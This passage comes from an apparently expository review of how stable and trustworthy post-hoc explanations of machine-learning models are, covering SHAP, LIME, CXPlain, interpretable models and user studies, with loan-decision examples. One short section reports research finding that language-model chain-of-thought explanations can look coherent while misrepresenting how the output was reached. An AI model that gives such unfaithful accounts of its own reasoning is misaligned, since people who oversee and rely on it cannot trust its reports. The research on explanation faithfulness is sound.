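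### Stable explanations of a different quantity

A bank could reduce the variation by using k-means to group similar cases in the background data and replace each group with one representative case. Hwang and colleagues found that this made SHAP explanations much more repeatable. But SHAP values are defined relative to the background data, so after this change the program may be estimating a different quantity.

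Suppose a model uses only loan size, and predicts a 0.70 probability of default for loans above 15,000 dollars and 0.30 otherwise. The background data has four loans, of 10,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 28,000 dollars, and the applicant wants 18,000. K-means with a single group averages the four loans to 16,000, which the SHAP software rounds to the nearest value in the data, 14,000.

| Background | Average output | Attribution of the loan |
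|---|---|---|
| All four loans | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| One loan drawn at random | 0.30 or 0.70 | 0.40 in three runs out of four, otherwise 0 |
| K-means representative | 0.30 | 0.40 in every run |

The values from the random draws vary a lot, but they average 0.30, the value for the full data. K-means returns 0.40 every time, so an interval based on any number of reruns would have zero width and exclude 0.30.

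Hwang and colleagues used the Give Me Some Credit dataset to compare explanations from 100 background cases with a reference that used the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference in 89 per cent of comparisons when the background cases were chosen with k-means, 16 per cent with CTE and 6 per cent with random draws. The decision tree gives the clearest comparison because some neural-network runs did not reproduce their reference's model output.

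The k-means explanations correctly compare the applicant with the representative cases, but they are misleading if the bank says they compare her with its past borrowers.

### Retraining the model

To measure the effect of retraining, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, trained sets of models on random parts of the same data and measured how much each attribution varied across the set. They compared ordinary cases with those on which the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly. For census-income data, the average variances, multiplied by 1,000, were:

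| Explainer | Ordinary cases | Cases with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.0 | 46.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 20.4 | 20.0 |

The first three rows cover explanations of boosted trees, and the last two cover explanations of neural networks. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, is the only method whose variance didn't rise. KernelSHAP's variance is more than twice that of the exact values for the same type of model, probably because it adds its own sampling error.

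Part of this result follows from arithmetic. SHAP attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, so across a set of models

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)-\bar f\bigr)=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j)$$

Here $\bar f$ is each model's average output over the background data. If predictions vary across models while the average outputs stay similar, some attributions must vary too. But attributions can also vary when the predictions are identical. Suppose the attributions are 0.30 for the credit score and 0.15 for the loan in half of the bank's models, and 0.10 and 0.35 in the other half. In every model, the job's attribution is 0.05 and the prediction is 0.70. The prediction has no variance, but the credit score's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.10.

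Shaikhina and colleagues prove that if the bank used the average of these models, the averaged model's SHAP values would be the average of the individual models' SHAP values. In this example, the credit score would get 0.20 and the loan 0.25. These values are correct for the averaged model, but they don't match those of any individual model.

Choosing between the models by how sensible their explanations look is risky. In an example based on a real case, Shaikhina and colleagues describe an insurer's data scientist who rejected accurate models because their use of driving history seemed implausible. The replacement model was just as accurate in testing, but then rated a larger share of new customers as low risk. The team suspected it was missing likely claimants and withdrew it.

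Requiring models to be more accurate may not make their explanations agree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared pairs of nearly equally accurate models that predicted the same class for the same input. Models that differed only in their random starting weights often had markedly different attributions. On image data, requiring accuracy closer to the best model's made little difference to how much the explanations overlapped. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies cases where predictions agree and treats the choice of model family as a source of disagreement between explanations, separate from retraining within one family.

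### Estimating model uncertainty without retraining

Retraining a large model many times can be expensive. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, describe an approximation that needs only one trained model. If small random changes to the model's weights have covariance matrix $\Sigma_\omega$, the covariance of the attributions is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(e)\approx J\,\Sigma_\omega\,J^\top,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial\omega_j}$$

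where $e$ is the vector of attributions and $\omega$ the vector of weights. The matrix $J$ records how fast each attribution changes with each weight. The same formula works for uncertainty in the input, with derivatives with respect to the input features.

The smooth version of the loan model had the output $0.20+0.20a+0.10b+0.15ab+0.05c$. For the refused applicant, integrated gradients gives the credit score the coefficient of $a$ plus half the coefficient of $ab$, which is 0.275. If each coefficient has an independent standard deviation of 0.02, the variance of that attribution is $0.02^2\times(1^2+0.5^2)=0.0005$. The results are:

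| Feature | Attribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 0.275 | 0.022 |
| Large loan | 0.175 | 0.022 |
| Short time in job | 0.05 | 0.020 |

Chiaburu and colleagues tested the formula on two small neural networks, one for handwritten digits and one for the fuel consumption of cars. When they changed only the last layer's weights, the formula agreed closely with simulations for all five explainers. A regression network's output is normally a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, so most attributions are linear in those weights and a linear approximation is bound to work well. The test doesn't show how well the formula would work for changes throughout a network.

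The formula was less reliable for changes to the input. On the car data, two gradient-based methods had almost no variance under small changes, because the network was piecewise linear and its gradient was constant within each piece. In simulations on the digit data, the variance of the gradient-based methods stayed high however small the changes were, so the formula badly underestimated it.

The user also has to decide how uncertain the weights are. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, estimate this from how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. They then draw new weights from the resulting normal distribution and explain each version of the network. In one example, three versions correctly recognised a voltage signal with both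 a flicker and a sag, but their explanations differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both accounted for the decision. Because every version is a variation on one trained network, this method can miss very different networks that retraining might find.

**Calibrated Explanations** starts from uncertainty in the predicted probability instead of the weights, and carries it into the feature scores. It uses a technique called Venn-Abers calibration, which needs past cases with known outcomes. For a new applicant, the program adds her to those cases twice, once as someone who repaid and once as someone who defaulted. Each time, it fits a curve that converts the model's scores into default probabilities and never slopes downwards. This gives a lower probability $p_0$ and an upper one $p_1$. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives a formula for combining them into a single estimate:

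$$\hat p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

Suppose the applicant's interval is 0.62 to 0.74, and it would be 0.30 to 0.36 if she had a typical credit score. The single estimates are 0.66 and 0.34, so the low score adds about 0.32. Subtracting opposite ends of the intervals is a simple way to include the uncertainty, and it gives a range of 0.26 to 0.44 for the score's effect.

Both *Classifier Calibration at Scale* and *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), which presents a quicker version of the method, state that the interval must contain the true probability. The argument is that the applicant will either repay or default, so one of the two curves used the correct label. But this guarantees only that the probabilities are right on average, not for each person. Suppose a model gives every borrower the same score, but half have a 10 per cent risk of default and half have a 50 per cent risk. If 300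 of 999 past borrowers defaulted, the interval for a new applicant is 0.300 to 0.301, which is narrow but contains neither group's actual risk.

### Do confident predictions have stable explanations?

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) proposes using a model's epistemic uncertainty to decide which predictions to explain. This uncertainty comes from having too little training data about similar cases. In a random forest, the paper measures it by how much the trees' predictions vary.

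To test stability, they added noise to the input and compared the ranking of features before and after. Across three datasets, explanations were much less stable for the third of cases with the highest uncertainty than for the rest. In a further test, they called an explanation stable if its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.7. The first column below follows from the precision and recall they report:

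| Dataset | Stable explanations, all cases | Stable explanations, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

The test measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs, so some of the improvement may come from dropping the noisiest copies. The method also failed in one setting, LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, where dropping the more uncertain half lowered the average rank correlation from 0.747 to 0.725.

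Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful to the model, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they set the features with the largest attributions to typical values, uncertain predictions changed less than confident ones. This can also happen with a faithful explanation if the prediction was already close to average, because its attributions are then small. They also retrained the models with meaningless features added to the data, and SHAP gave these features more weight in uncertain cases. Those weights could be correct if the models had learned to use noise.

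Hwang and colleagues compared how stable explanations were for confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of confident predictions were generally more stable, but many still changed from run to run. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several types of model.

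The two studies are compatible because they measured different things:

| | Mikriukov and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction counts as certain if | Trees, or repeated passes through a network, agree | Its probability is close to 0 or 1 |
| Between explanations, the researchers change | The input | The background data |
| Random error from the explainer | None in the main tests, which used TreeSHAP | Present |

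Low epistemic uncertainty suggests that the model behaves consistently on cases similar to the applicant's. It does not affect how many background cases the explainer draws or how close together the attributions are.

The Give Me Some Credit dataset shows how a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Only 6.7 per cent of its borrowers got into serious difficulty, so a prediction of 0.03 is confident but only about 0.037 below the average. The ten attributions must add up to −0.037, so unless large ones cancel out, they are all small and even minor errors can reorder them. For a prediction of 0.50, the attributions add up to about 0.43, so the gaps between them can be larger. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small attributions may explain the instability, but they did not test this separately.

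The German credit applicant shows another way this can happen. Her prediction of 0.94 was far above the average, but the attributions were spread over many features, and the largest median attribution was only 0.055. A bank that explained only predictions with low model uncertainty could still give an applicant like her three reasons that would change on a second run, so it would also need to rerun the explainer.

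## Can an explainer be a black box itself?

Rerunning an explainer shows how much its output varies, but not how the explainer works or whether its output is right. A user who doesn't understand the explainer may simply have acquired a second black box. The argument runs as follows:

1. The user cannot see how the explainer reached its output.
2. When an explanation looks wrong, the user therefore cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.
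3. A user who trusts the model because of its explanations therefore depends on the explainer being right.
4. So the explainer has not removed the need for blind trust, only moved it.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 bank models rely on the day of the week when refusing loans. An explainer gives the day as the main reason for 90 per cent of those models, and wrongly does the same for 10 per cent of the rest. That makes 45 correct explanations and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the explanations that cite the day are the explainer's mistakes. A user who sees only one of them can't tell whether it is correct.

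Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, comes closest to making this argument. She writes that if nobody can be certain an explanation is correct, nobody can know whether to trust the explanation or the model, and a developer looking for faults has to check two models instead of one. But her objection rests on explanations being inaccurate, not on explainers being hard to read, so it applies even to LIME, whose surrogate is a short sum that is easy to follow.

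Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, write that the attempt to open black boxes has created another, "the black-box of XAI per se". They are criticising the research field for its conflicting goals and inconsistent definitions, not describing how a particular explainer works.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin claims that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. This holds for a surrogate that has to reproduce all of the model's outputs, but not for exact SHAP values, which are correct for the quantity they define. The attributions of 0.275, 0.175 and 0.05 for the bank's model can be correct even though nobody could rebuild the model from them.

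Rudin's argument is stronger for explanations that match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS risk scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear model could give race a weight even if COMPAS never used race.

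Her alternative is to use a model that needs no explainer. An algorithm called CORELS, run on data from Broward County in Florida, produced three rules that predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, but its rates of correct predictions and errors were similar to those of the three rules.

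Short models are also easier to use correctly. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of entering each factor wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three factors.

CORELS finds its rules by solving a special case of

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1_{f\text{ misclassifies case }i}+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

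where $\mathcal F$ is a family of simple models, such as lists of rules, and $n$ is the number of training cases. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard to solve in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin argues that, contrary to what many developers assume, a simple model need not be less accurate when the data has meaningful features, which would include most loan applications. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computation, and that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though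 she had not come across one. Much of this evidence comes from her own projects, so it is a stronger case for trying an interpretable model first than for a general rule.

She nevertheless suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger rule so that the deployer has to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

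An interpretable model can still leave open how to rank the reasons for a decision. If the bank's actual model were the earlier smooth formula for the refused loan, a loan officer could see exactly what it computes. But to rank its reasons for a refusal, the bank would still have to choose how to divide the interaction of 0.15 between the credit score and the loan.

### Four ways an explainer can be opaque

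Users may be unable to see how an explainer works for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

| What the user can't see | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that is public but unfamiliar | A loan officer has never read how LIME works | Documentation, or advice from someone who knows the method |
| Default settings | LIME's kernel width or SHAP's background data | Printing the settings with the explanation |
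| How well a surrogate fits | LIME's R², which is missing from its chart | Showing the score |
| How a trained explainer turns inputs into scores | A neural network that outputs feature importance | Testing its output |

The argument's first premise may hold for the loan officer in all four rows. But an auditor who has LIME's code, settings and perturbations can recompute the explanation and check how well the surrogate fits. Only a trained explainer remains hard to understand even when everything about it is public.

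Publishing an explainer's settings doesn't show whether they are good. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, point out that the settings producing the most faithful explanations depend on the black box, which is what the user is trying to understand.

The person choosing the settings may also have an interest in the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes developers fixing their own model from a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may contest it. The developers want the most informative explanation, but the bank has a reason to choose one that is hard to challenge. People can also deliberately mislead an explainer.

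### CXPlain: a neural network that explains other models

CXPlain is the clearest example of an explainer that is itself a black box. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, train a second model, in their experiments a neural network, to predict how important each feature is to the first. The training targets come from past cases with known outcomes. For each case, the program masks one feature at a time, for example by replacing it with its average, and measures how much the first model's error grows:

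$$\Delta_i=\mathcal L\bigl(y,f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr)-\mathcal L\bigl(y,f(x)\bigr),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j\Delta_j}$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome, $\mathcal L$ measures error, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the case with feature $i$ masked. The target $\omega_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total increase in error.

Suppose the refused applicant's data is in the training set because another bank gave her the loan and she defaulted. If the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, and masking has the same effect as filling in background data, the targets are:

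| Feature masked | Default probability | Error | Increase in error | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.357 | – | – |
| Low credit score | 0.35 | 1.050 | 0.693 | 57% |
| Large loan | 0.45 | 0.799 | 0.442 | 37% |
| Short time in job | 0.65 | 0.431 | 0.074 | 6% |

If she had repaid, masking any of the three features would have reduced the error, so all three increases would be negative. Dividing each by their negative total would still give positive shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The shares therefore don't show whether a feature improved the model's prediction or made it worse. If some of the increases were positive and others negative, the formula as printed could give shares below zero or above 100 per cent.

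The explainer network receives the application and outputs one share per feature. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the target shares and the network's output. Anchors' confidence bounds use the same measure. Since the network doesn't see the outcome, its best output is the average target for applicants with the same data. If 70 per cent of them defaulted, the average target would be about 55 per cent for the credit score, 37 for the loan and 7 for the job.

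Preparing the targets takes one model run per case plus one more for each of its features, or 40,000 runs for 10,000 applicants with three features. After that, CXPlain can explain a new application without running the bank's model. This makes it much faster than LIME or KernelSHAP, but it also means the explanations wouldn't change if the bank replaced its model and kept the old explainer.

Schwab and Karlen use the bootstrap to get intervals. They draw a new training set of the original size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and train an explainer on it. After doing this many times, they take the median of the explainers' scores for a feature as its importance and a range of those scores as the interval. With 100 explainers, a 90 per cent interval leaves out roughly the five lowest and five highest scores.

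Schwab and Karlen tested the scores on images by masking the pixels that each explainer ranked highest and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell. They used 100 test images of handwritten digits and 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras. The better version of CXPlain was competitive with the best existing method on the digits and beat LIME, the strongest competitor, on the photographs.

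The CXPlain paper tested the intervals by ranking pixels by their actual effect on the classifier and by CXPlain's scores, then using the difference between the two ranks as the error. Wider intervals tended to go with larger errors. The correlation was significantly better than chance with only five explainers and improved with 100.

So the intervals contain some information about which scores are unreliable, but the test doesn't show that they are the right width. Dividing every interval's width by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, even though far fewer intervals would contain the correct value. A test of interval coverage, such as the one for BayesLIME, would detect this.

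The intervals also miss errors that all the explainers share. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a low credit score or a large loan, and an applicant has both. Masking either feature alone changes nothing, so both have a target importance of zero. If time in the current job has even a small effect, it gets all of the importance. Explainers trained on different samples would learn much the same targets, so the intervals could be narrow even though the explanation leaves out both real reasons.

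The choice of network can produce shared errors too. On the digits, a network designed for images gave significantly more accurate scores than a general-purpose one. Training 100 copies of the general-purpose network doesn't reveal this gap, because it only measures how much the copies differ from one another.

CXPlain is also much harder to read than LIME. LIME's surrogate for the refused loan consists of four numbers, a starting value and three attributions. A fairly small CXPlain explainer network, with three inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs, has 4,611 parameters, and an ensemble of 100 such networks has 461,100. CXPlain does report more about its uncertainty, since it gives an interval for every score and the standard lime package reports no sampling error.

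CXPlain may also be more repeatable than the other methods. On an artificial dataset with 100 features, Madaan and colleagues measured how often the top eight features changed rank between runs. They changed 16 per cent of the time for CXPlain, 76 for BayesLIME, 88 for KernelSHAP and 89 for LIME. The results on diabetes records are harder to interpret, because CXPlain's rankings agree perfectly on one measure but differ substantially on another.

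### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also be the explainer, for instance when a bank asks it to recommend a loan decision and explain it. The same network produces both the recommendation and the explanation, and it has too many parameters for any loan officer to follow. Afroogh and colleagues report that such explanations can seem coherent while misrepresenting the process behind the output. They cite work by Turpin and colleagues showing that this often happens with chain-of-thought explanations, in which the model writes out its reasoning in steps.

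If the language model also outputs a confidence of 90 per cent in its reasons, that figure is generated text, like the reasons themselves. Unlike a BayesLIME interval, it doesn't estimate a defined quantity. The bank could ask the same question ten times and count how often the reasons agree, but agreement wouldn't show that the reasons are correct, because a model can generate the same wrong reason every time.

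A written explanation can still be tested if it makes a definite claim. If the language model's explanation is that it refused the applicant because of her credit score, the bank can change the score, keep everything else the same and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Can an inaccurate explanation help?

One reply to Rudin, from the philosophy of science, is that scientific models often misrepresent things on purpose and people still learn from them. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature as if its molecules had no volume and didn't attract each other. Leaving out these properties makes the law simple, shows that they hardly matter under ordinary conditions, and lets a student concentrate on how pressure depends on temperature and volume. On this view, LIME does something similar when it replaces a complicated model with a short sum,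 so a mismatch between the two doesn't by itself prevent understanding.

The comparison works well for the refused loan. In that case, the surrogate's output is close to the model's, and its attributions correctly show that the credit score and the loan matter much more than the job.

But physicists also know when the gas law becomes inaccurate. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law is within about half a per cent of the more accurate van der Waals equation. In a one-litre container, it gives 24.6 atmospheres instead of 22.1. A LIME user likewise needs to know where the surrogate fails. A surrogate can usefully leave out factors that make no difference, but the one in the earlier fraud example was wrong to give a score of zero to the only two features the model used.

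The reply therefore answers the claim that an explanation has to match the model perfectly, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell a useful simplification from a bad one.

### Testing explainers on models with known answers

Another reply is that nobody has to understand an explainer to find out whether it works. Carmichael and Scheirer tested explainers on models built as a sum of separate parts:

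$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each part $f_j$ uses only the features in the set $D_j$, so a program can read off each part's exact contribution. The explainer can only run the model on inputs and get the outputs. The test then compares the explainer's attributions with the true contributions.

Interactions make the comparison harder because SHAP gives only one number per feature. The loan formula has separate parts for the credit score, the loan and the job, and a fourth part for the score and loan together. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group the parts that share features and compare their totals. The true contributions of the score, the loan and their interaction add up to 0.45, as do SHAP's attributions of 0.275 and 0.175, so SHAP passes. Attributions of 0.40 and 0.05 would also pass, because the test doesn't check how an explainer divides the interaction between the two features.

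An explainer could exploit this by attributing the whole output to all the features at once. To catch that, the framework also scores how closely the features in each attribution match those in the corresponding parts of the model. For each attribution and model part that have a feature in common, it divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either, then averages the results within each group and across groups. In the loan case, an explanation that gives one number per feature scores 0.875, and one that gives a single number for all the features scores 0.42.

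They ran the test on 2,000 randomly generated formulas and on models trained on real data. Some of the trained models were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and others were sums of small neural networks. The error below is a cosine distance, which is 0 when the attributions and true contributions are in the same proportions, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite:

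| Data and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO home loans, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO home loans, networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

The KernelSHAP version of SHAP also did best on the generated formulas, but all the explainers got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME could explain only 39 per cent of those formulas at all, compared with 91 per cent for SHAP.

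The comparison suits SHAP better than LIME. In a model without interactions, SHAP's attribution is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. The test adds that average back, so exact SHAP values always get a perfect score. LIME describes slopes. If a feature adds its square to the output and has a value of 1, its true contribution is 1, but a line fitted very close to that point has a slope of 2. The test multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so it treats LIME's estimate of the contribution as 2. LIME has correctly described the effect of a small change, but the test measures the feature's whole contribution.

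A known answer is therefore correct only under a particular definition of importance. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise an earlier benchmark by Guidotti for using the slope as the correct answer, since a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. Users who want to know what a small change to a feature would do might prefer Guidotti's definition.

Carmichael and Scheirer say that their framework can expose poor explainers, but that passing its tests doesn't prove an explainer is faithful for every model. The bank's own model probably can't be split into known parts, or the bank would already have the answer.

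Still, this kind of test largely avoids the problem of opacity because it uses only the explainer's output. It could be applied to CXPlain as easily as to LIME. If an explainer fails on a simple sum, the cause is an error in the explainer or a mismatch of definitions, not a hidden fault in the model. So, at least on the test cases, the user can tell the explainer's errors from the model's.

### Robustness before agreement

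In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking consistency in two steps when nobody knows a model's true reasons. The first step is to check that each explainer is robust by itself. Agreement between different explainers counts as evidence only if they pass that check.

Their requirement for a single explainer has two parts. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are two cases with their outputs, and $E(z)$ is the explanation of a case, then

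$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;d\bigl(E(z_i),E(z_j)\bigr)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\;\Rightarrow\;d\bigl(E(z_i),E(z_j)\bigr)>\delta'$$

where $d'$ measures the distance between cases and $d$ the distance between explanations. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. The user sets the limits $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon'$, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ to suit the application.

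An explainer that always answered "low credit score" would perfectly meet the requirement to explain similar cases similarly, but it would fail the requirement to explain different cases differently. Real methods fail this way too. In Rudin's example, the image highlighted to explain why a network might label a photograph "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Schuster and Boge cite a study in which several highlighting methods gave very similar results for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights.

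Requiring different cases to get different explanations can be too strict, since a bank may refuse two very different applicants for the same reason. Schuster and Boge therefore allow a weaker requirement, that different cases be unlikely to get similar explanations. Agreement between explainers is also hard to judge when they measure different quantities, as LIME and SHAP do, because their explanations can differ without either being wrong.

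Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. CXPlain could consistently assign zero importance to the two real reasons in the earlier example and still give different explanations for other cases. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how strongly robustness correlates with correct explanations. For now, passing a robustness check is only weak evidence in an explainer's favour, though failing one is a good reason to reject it.

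### Where the checks can stop

An error bar from an opaque explainer can be useful if someone has tested it against independently calculated values. Suppose a bank trains a network to imitate exact SHAP values because calculating them for every applicant takes too long. It sets aside 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, calculates their exact values and finds that 900 of the network's 90 per cent intervals contain them. Allowing for chance, the intervals' true coverage is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. The bank can then rely on the intervals for similar applicants without understanding the network.

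The result would not show that the background data was suitable, or that SHAP values answer the applicant's question. It could also stop being true if the bank changed its model or began to attract different applicants. An untested interval from the same network would be much less useful, because the network that may have got the attribution wrong also estimated the error.

The test also relies on software that might have faults, but the checking can end at a calculation that someone can verify directly. The refused loan has only eight combinations of kept and replaced features, so an analyst can run the model on all of them and work out the SHAP values by hand. For a larger model, the analyst can test a specific claim. If an explanation implies that an average credit score would have lowered the default probability to about 0.38, the analyst can run the model once for each background case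 and find that the real figure is 0.35.

Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners who can test explanations this way would often do better to test the decisions directly. That is true if they want to know whether a bank treats two groups differently, since they can compare its decisions for each group without any attributions. An explanation can still help them choose which of many possible tests to run first.

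Afroogh and colleagues also favour testing over explanation. They point out that people have used paracetamol safely for over a century although scientists don't fully understand how it works. By the same reasoning, a well-tested explainer would be acceptable even if nobody could interpret it. But unlike a clinical trial, which measures whether patients recover, a test of an explainer has to measure whether its reasons are correct, and that requires first defining a correct reason.

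The bank or an auditor can make these checks because they can run the model as often as they like. The applicant usually can't, so she has to trust whoever did the testing. With a short list of rules like the one from CORELS, she could check the decision herself.

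## Does reporting uncertainty help people trust explanations appropriately?

Even a well-tested interval is useful only if the reader responds to it sensibly. Appropriate trust means relying on an explanation when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reads 100 explanations of refusals, 80 of which are right. If she accepts them all, she judges 80 correctly and relies on 20 wrong ones. A colleague who accepts 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones judges 88 correctly. The colleague's trust is more appropriate, although the first officer may like the explanations more and feel more confident.

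Trust in an explanation differs from trust in a prediction, since an explanation can correctly describe how a model reached a wrong prediction. Most experiments on displaying uncertainty concern predictions, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a good way to measure whether people trust a system appropriately. Members of the public judged 15 outputs of a system that classifies skin lesions, and the researchers compared their trust with how well the system had performed on those cases. Participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they had no reason to report more or less trust than they felt.

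User studies are uncommon in machine-learning research on explainability. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in only 11 per cent. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, which have more. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they also surveyed, 59 per cent had used explanations to increase trust, and 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

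### Feeling informed about a refused loan

People's own reports are a poor guide to what they have learned from an explanation. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. The others got a points system that showed the whole model, SHAP attributions, or a counterfactual explanation giving the loan amount and duration that would have changed the decision.

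Participants rated how well they could change their application and predict the algorithm's decision in other cases. They then answered two test questions on each. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, and the average number of correct answers out of two:

| Explanation | Felt able to change the application | Correct answers | Felt able to predict other cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
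| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| SHAP | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

SHAP explanations made people feel more able to change their application, but they did barely better on the test than people who saw no explanation. One of the correct answers was to ask for more money, 3,500 euros instead of 1,500, which few applicants would guess. SHAP attributions show how much the loan amount contributed to the refusal, but not what would happen if the applicant asked for a different amount. Counterfactual explanations made people feel more able to predict other cases but made them worse at it.

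A third test asked whether particular features had counted for or against the applicant. Participants did best with SHAP, averaging 1.52 correct answers, compared with 1.36 with the points system and 1.06 with no explanation. So they had learned something from the SHAP attributions, but they overestimated what they could do with that knowledge.

The study used only one loan application, and none of the explanations stated any uncertainty. It still shows why a rise in reported trust or understanding is weak evidence that an uncertainty display works.

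### The Anchors user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can tell when an explanation applies to a new case. They recruited 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine-learning course, and asked them to predict what a model would output. They told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

Two of the tasks used tables of income and reoffending data. For each dataset, the students looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. A student who saw LIME explanations for one dataset saw Anchors rules for the other. The other two tasks each used a photograph and a model that answers questions about it. Students predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations,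 and again switched methods between the two photographs. LIME explanations had at most five terms, and Anchors rules had one to five conditions.

| Task | Measure | No explanation | One LIME | One anchor | Two LIME | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Ventured a prediction | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| | Right when they did | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 89.9% | 87.4% |
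| | Seconds per prediction | 29.8 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Reoffending | Ventured a prediction | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| | Right when they did | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 72.9% | 95.8% |
| | Seconds per prediction | 35.7 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First photograph | Ventured a prediction | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% | – | – |
| | Right when they did | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | – | – |
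| | Seconds per prediction | 18.7 | 8.6 | 5.4 | – | – |
| Second photograph | Ventured a prediction | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% | – | – |
| | Right when they did | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | – | – |
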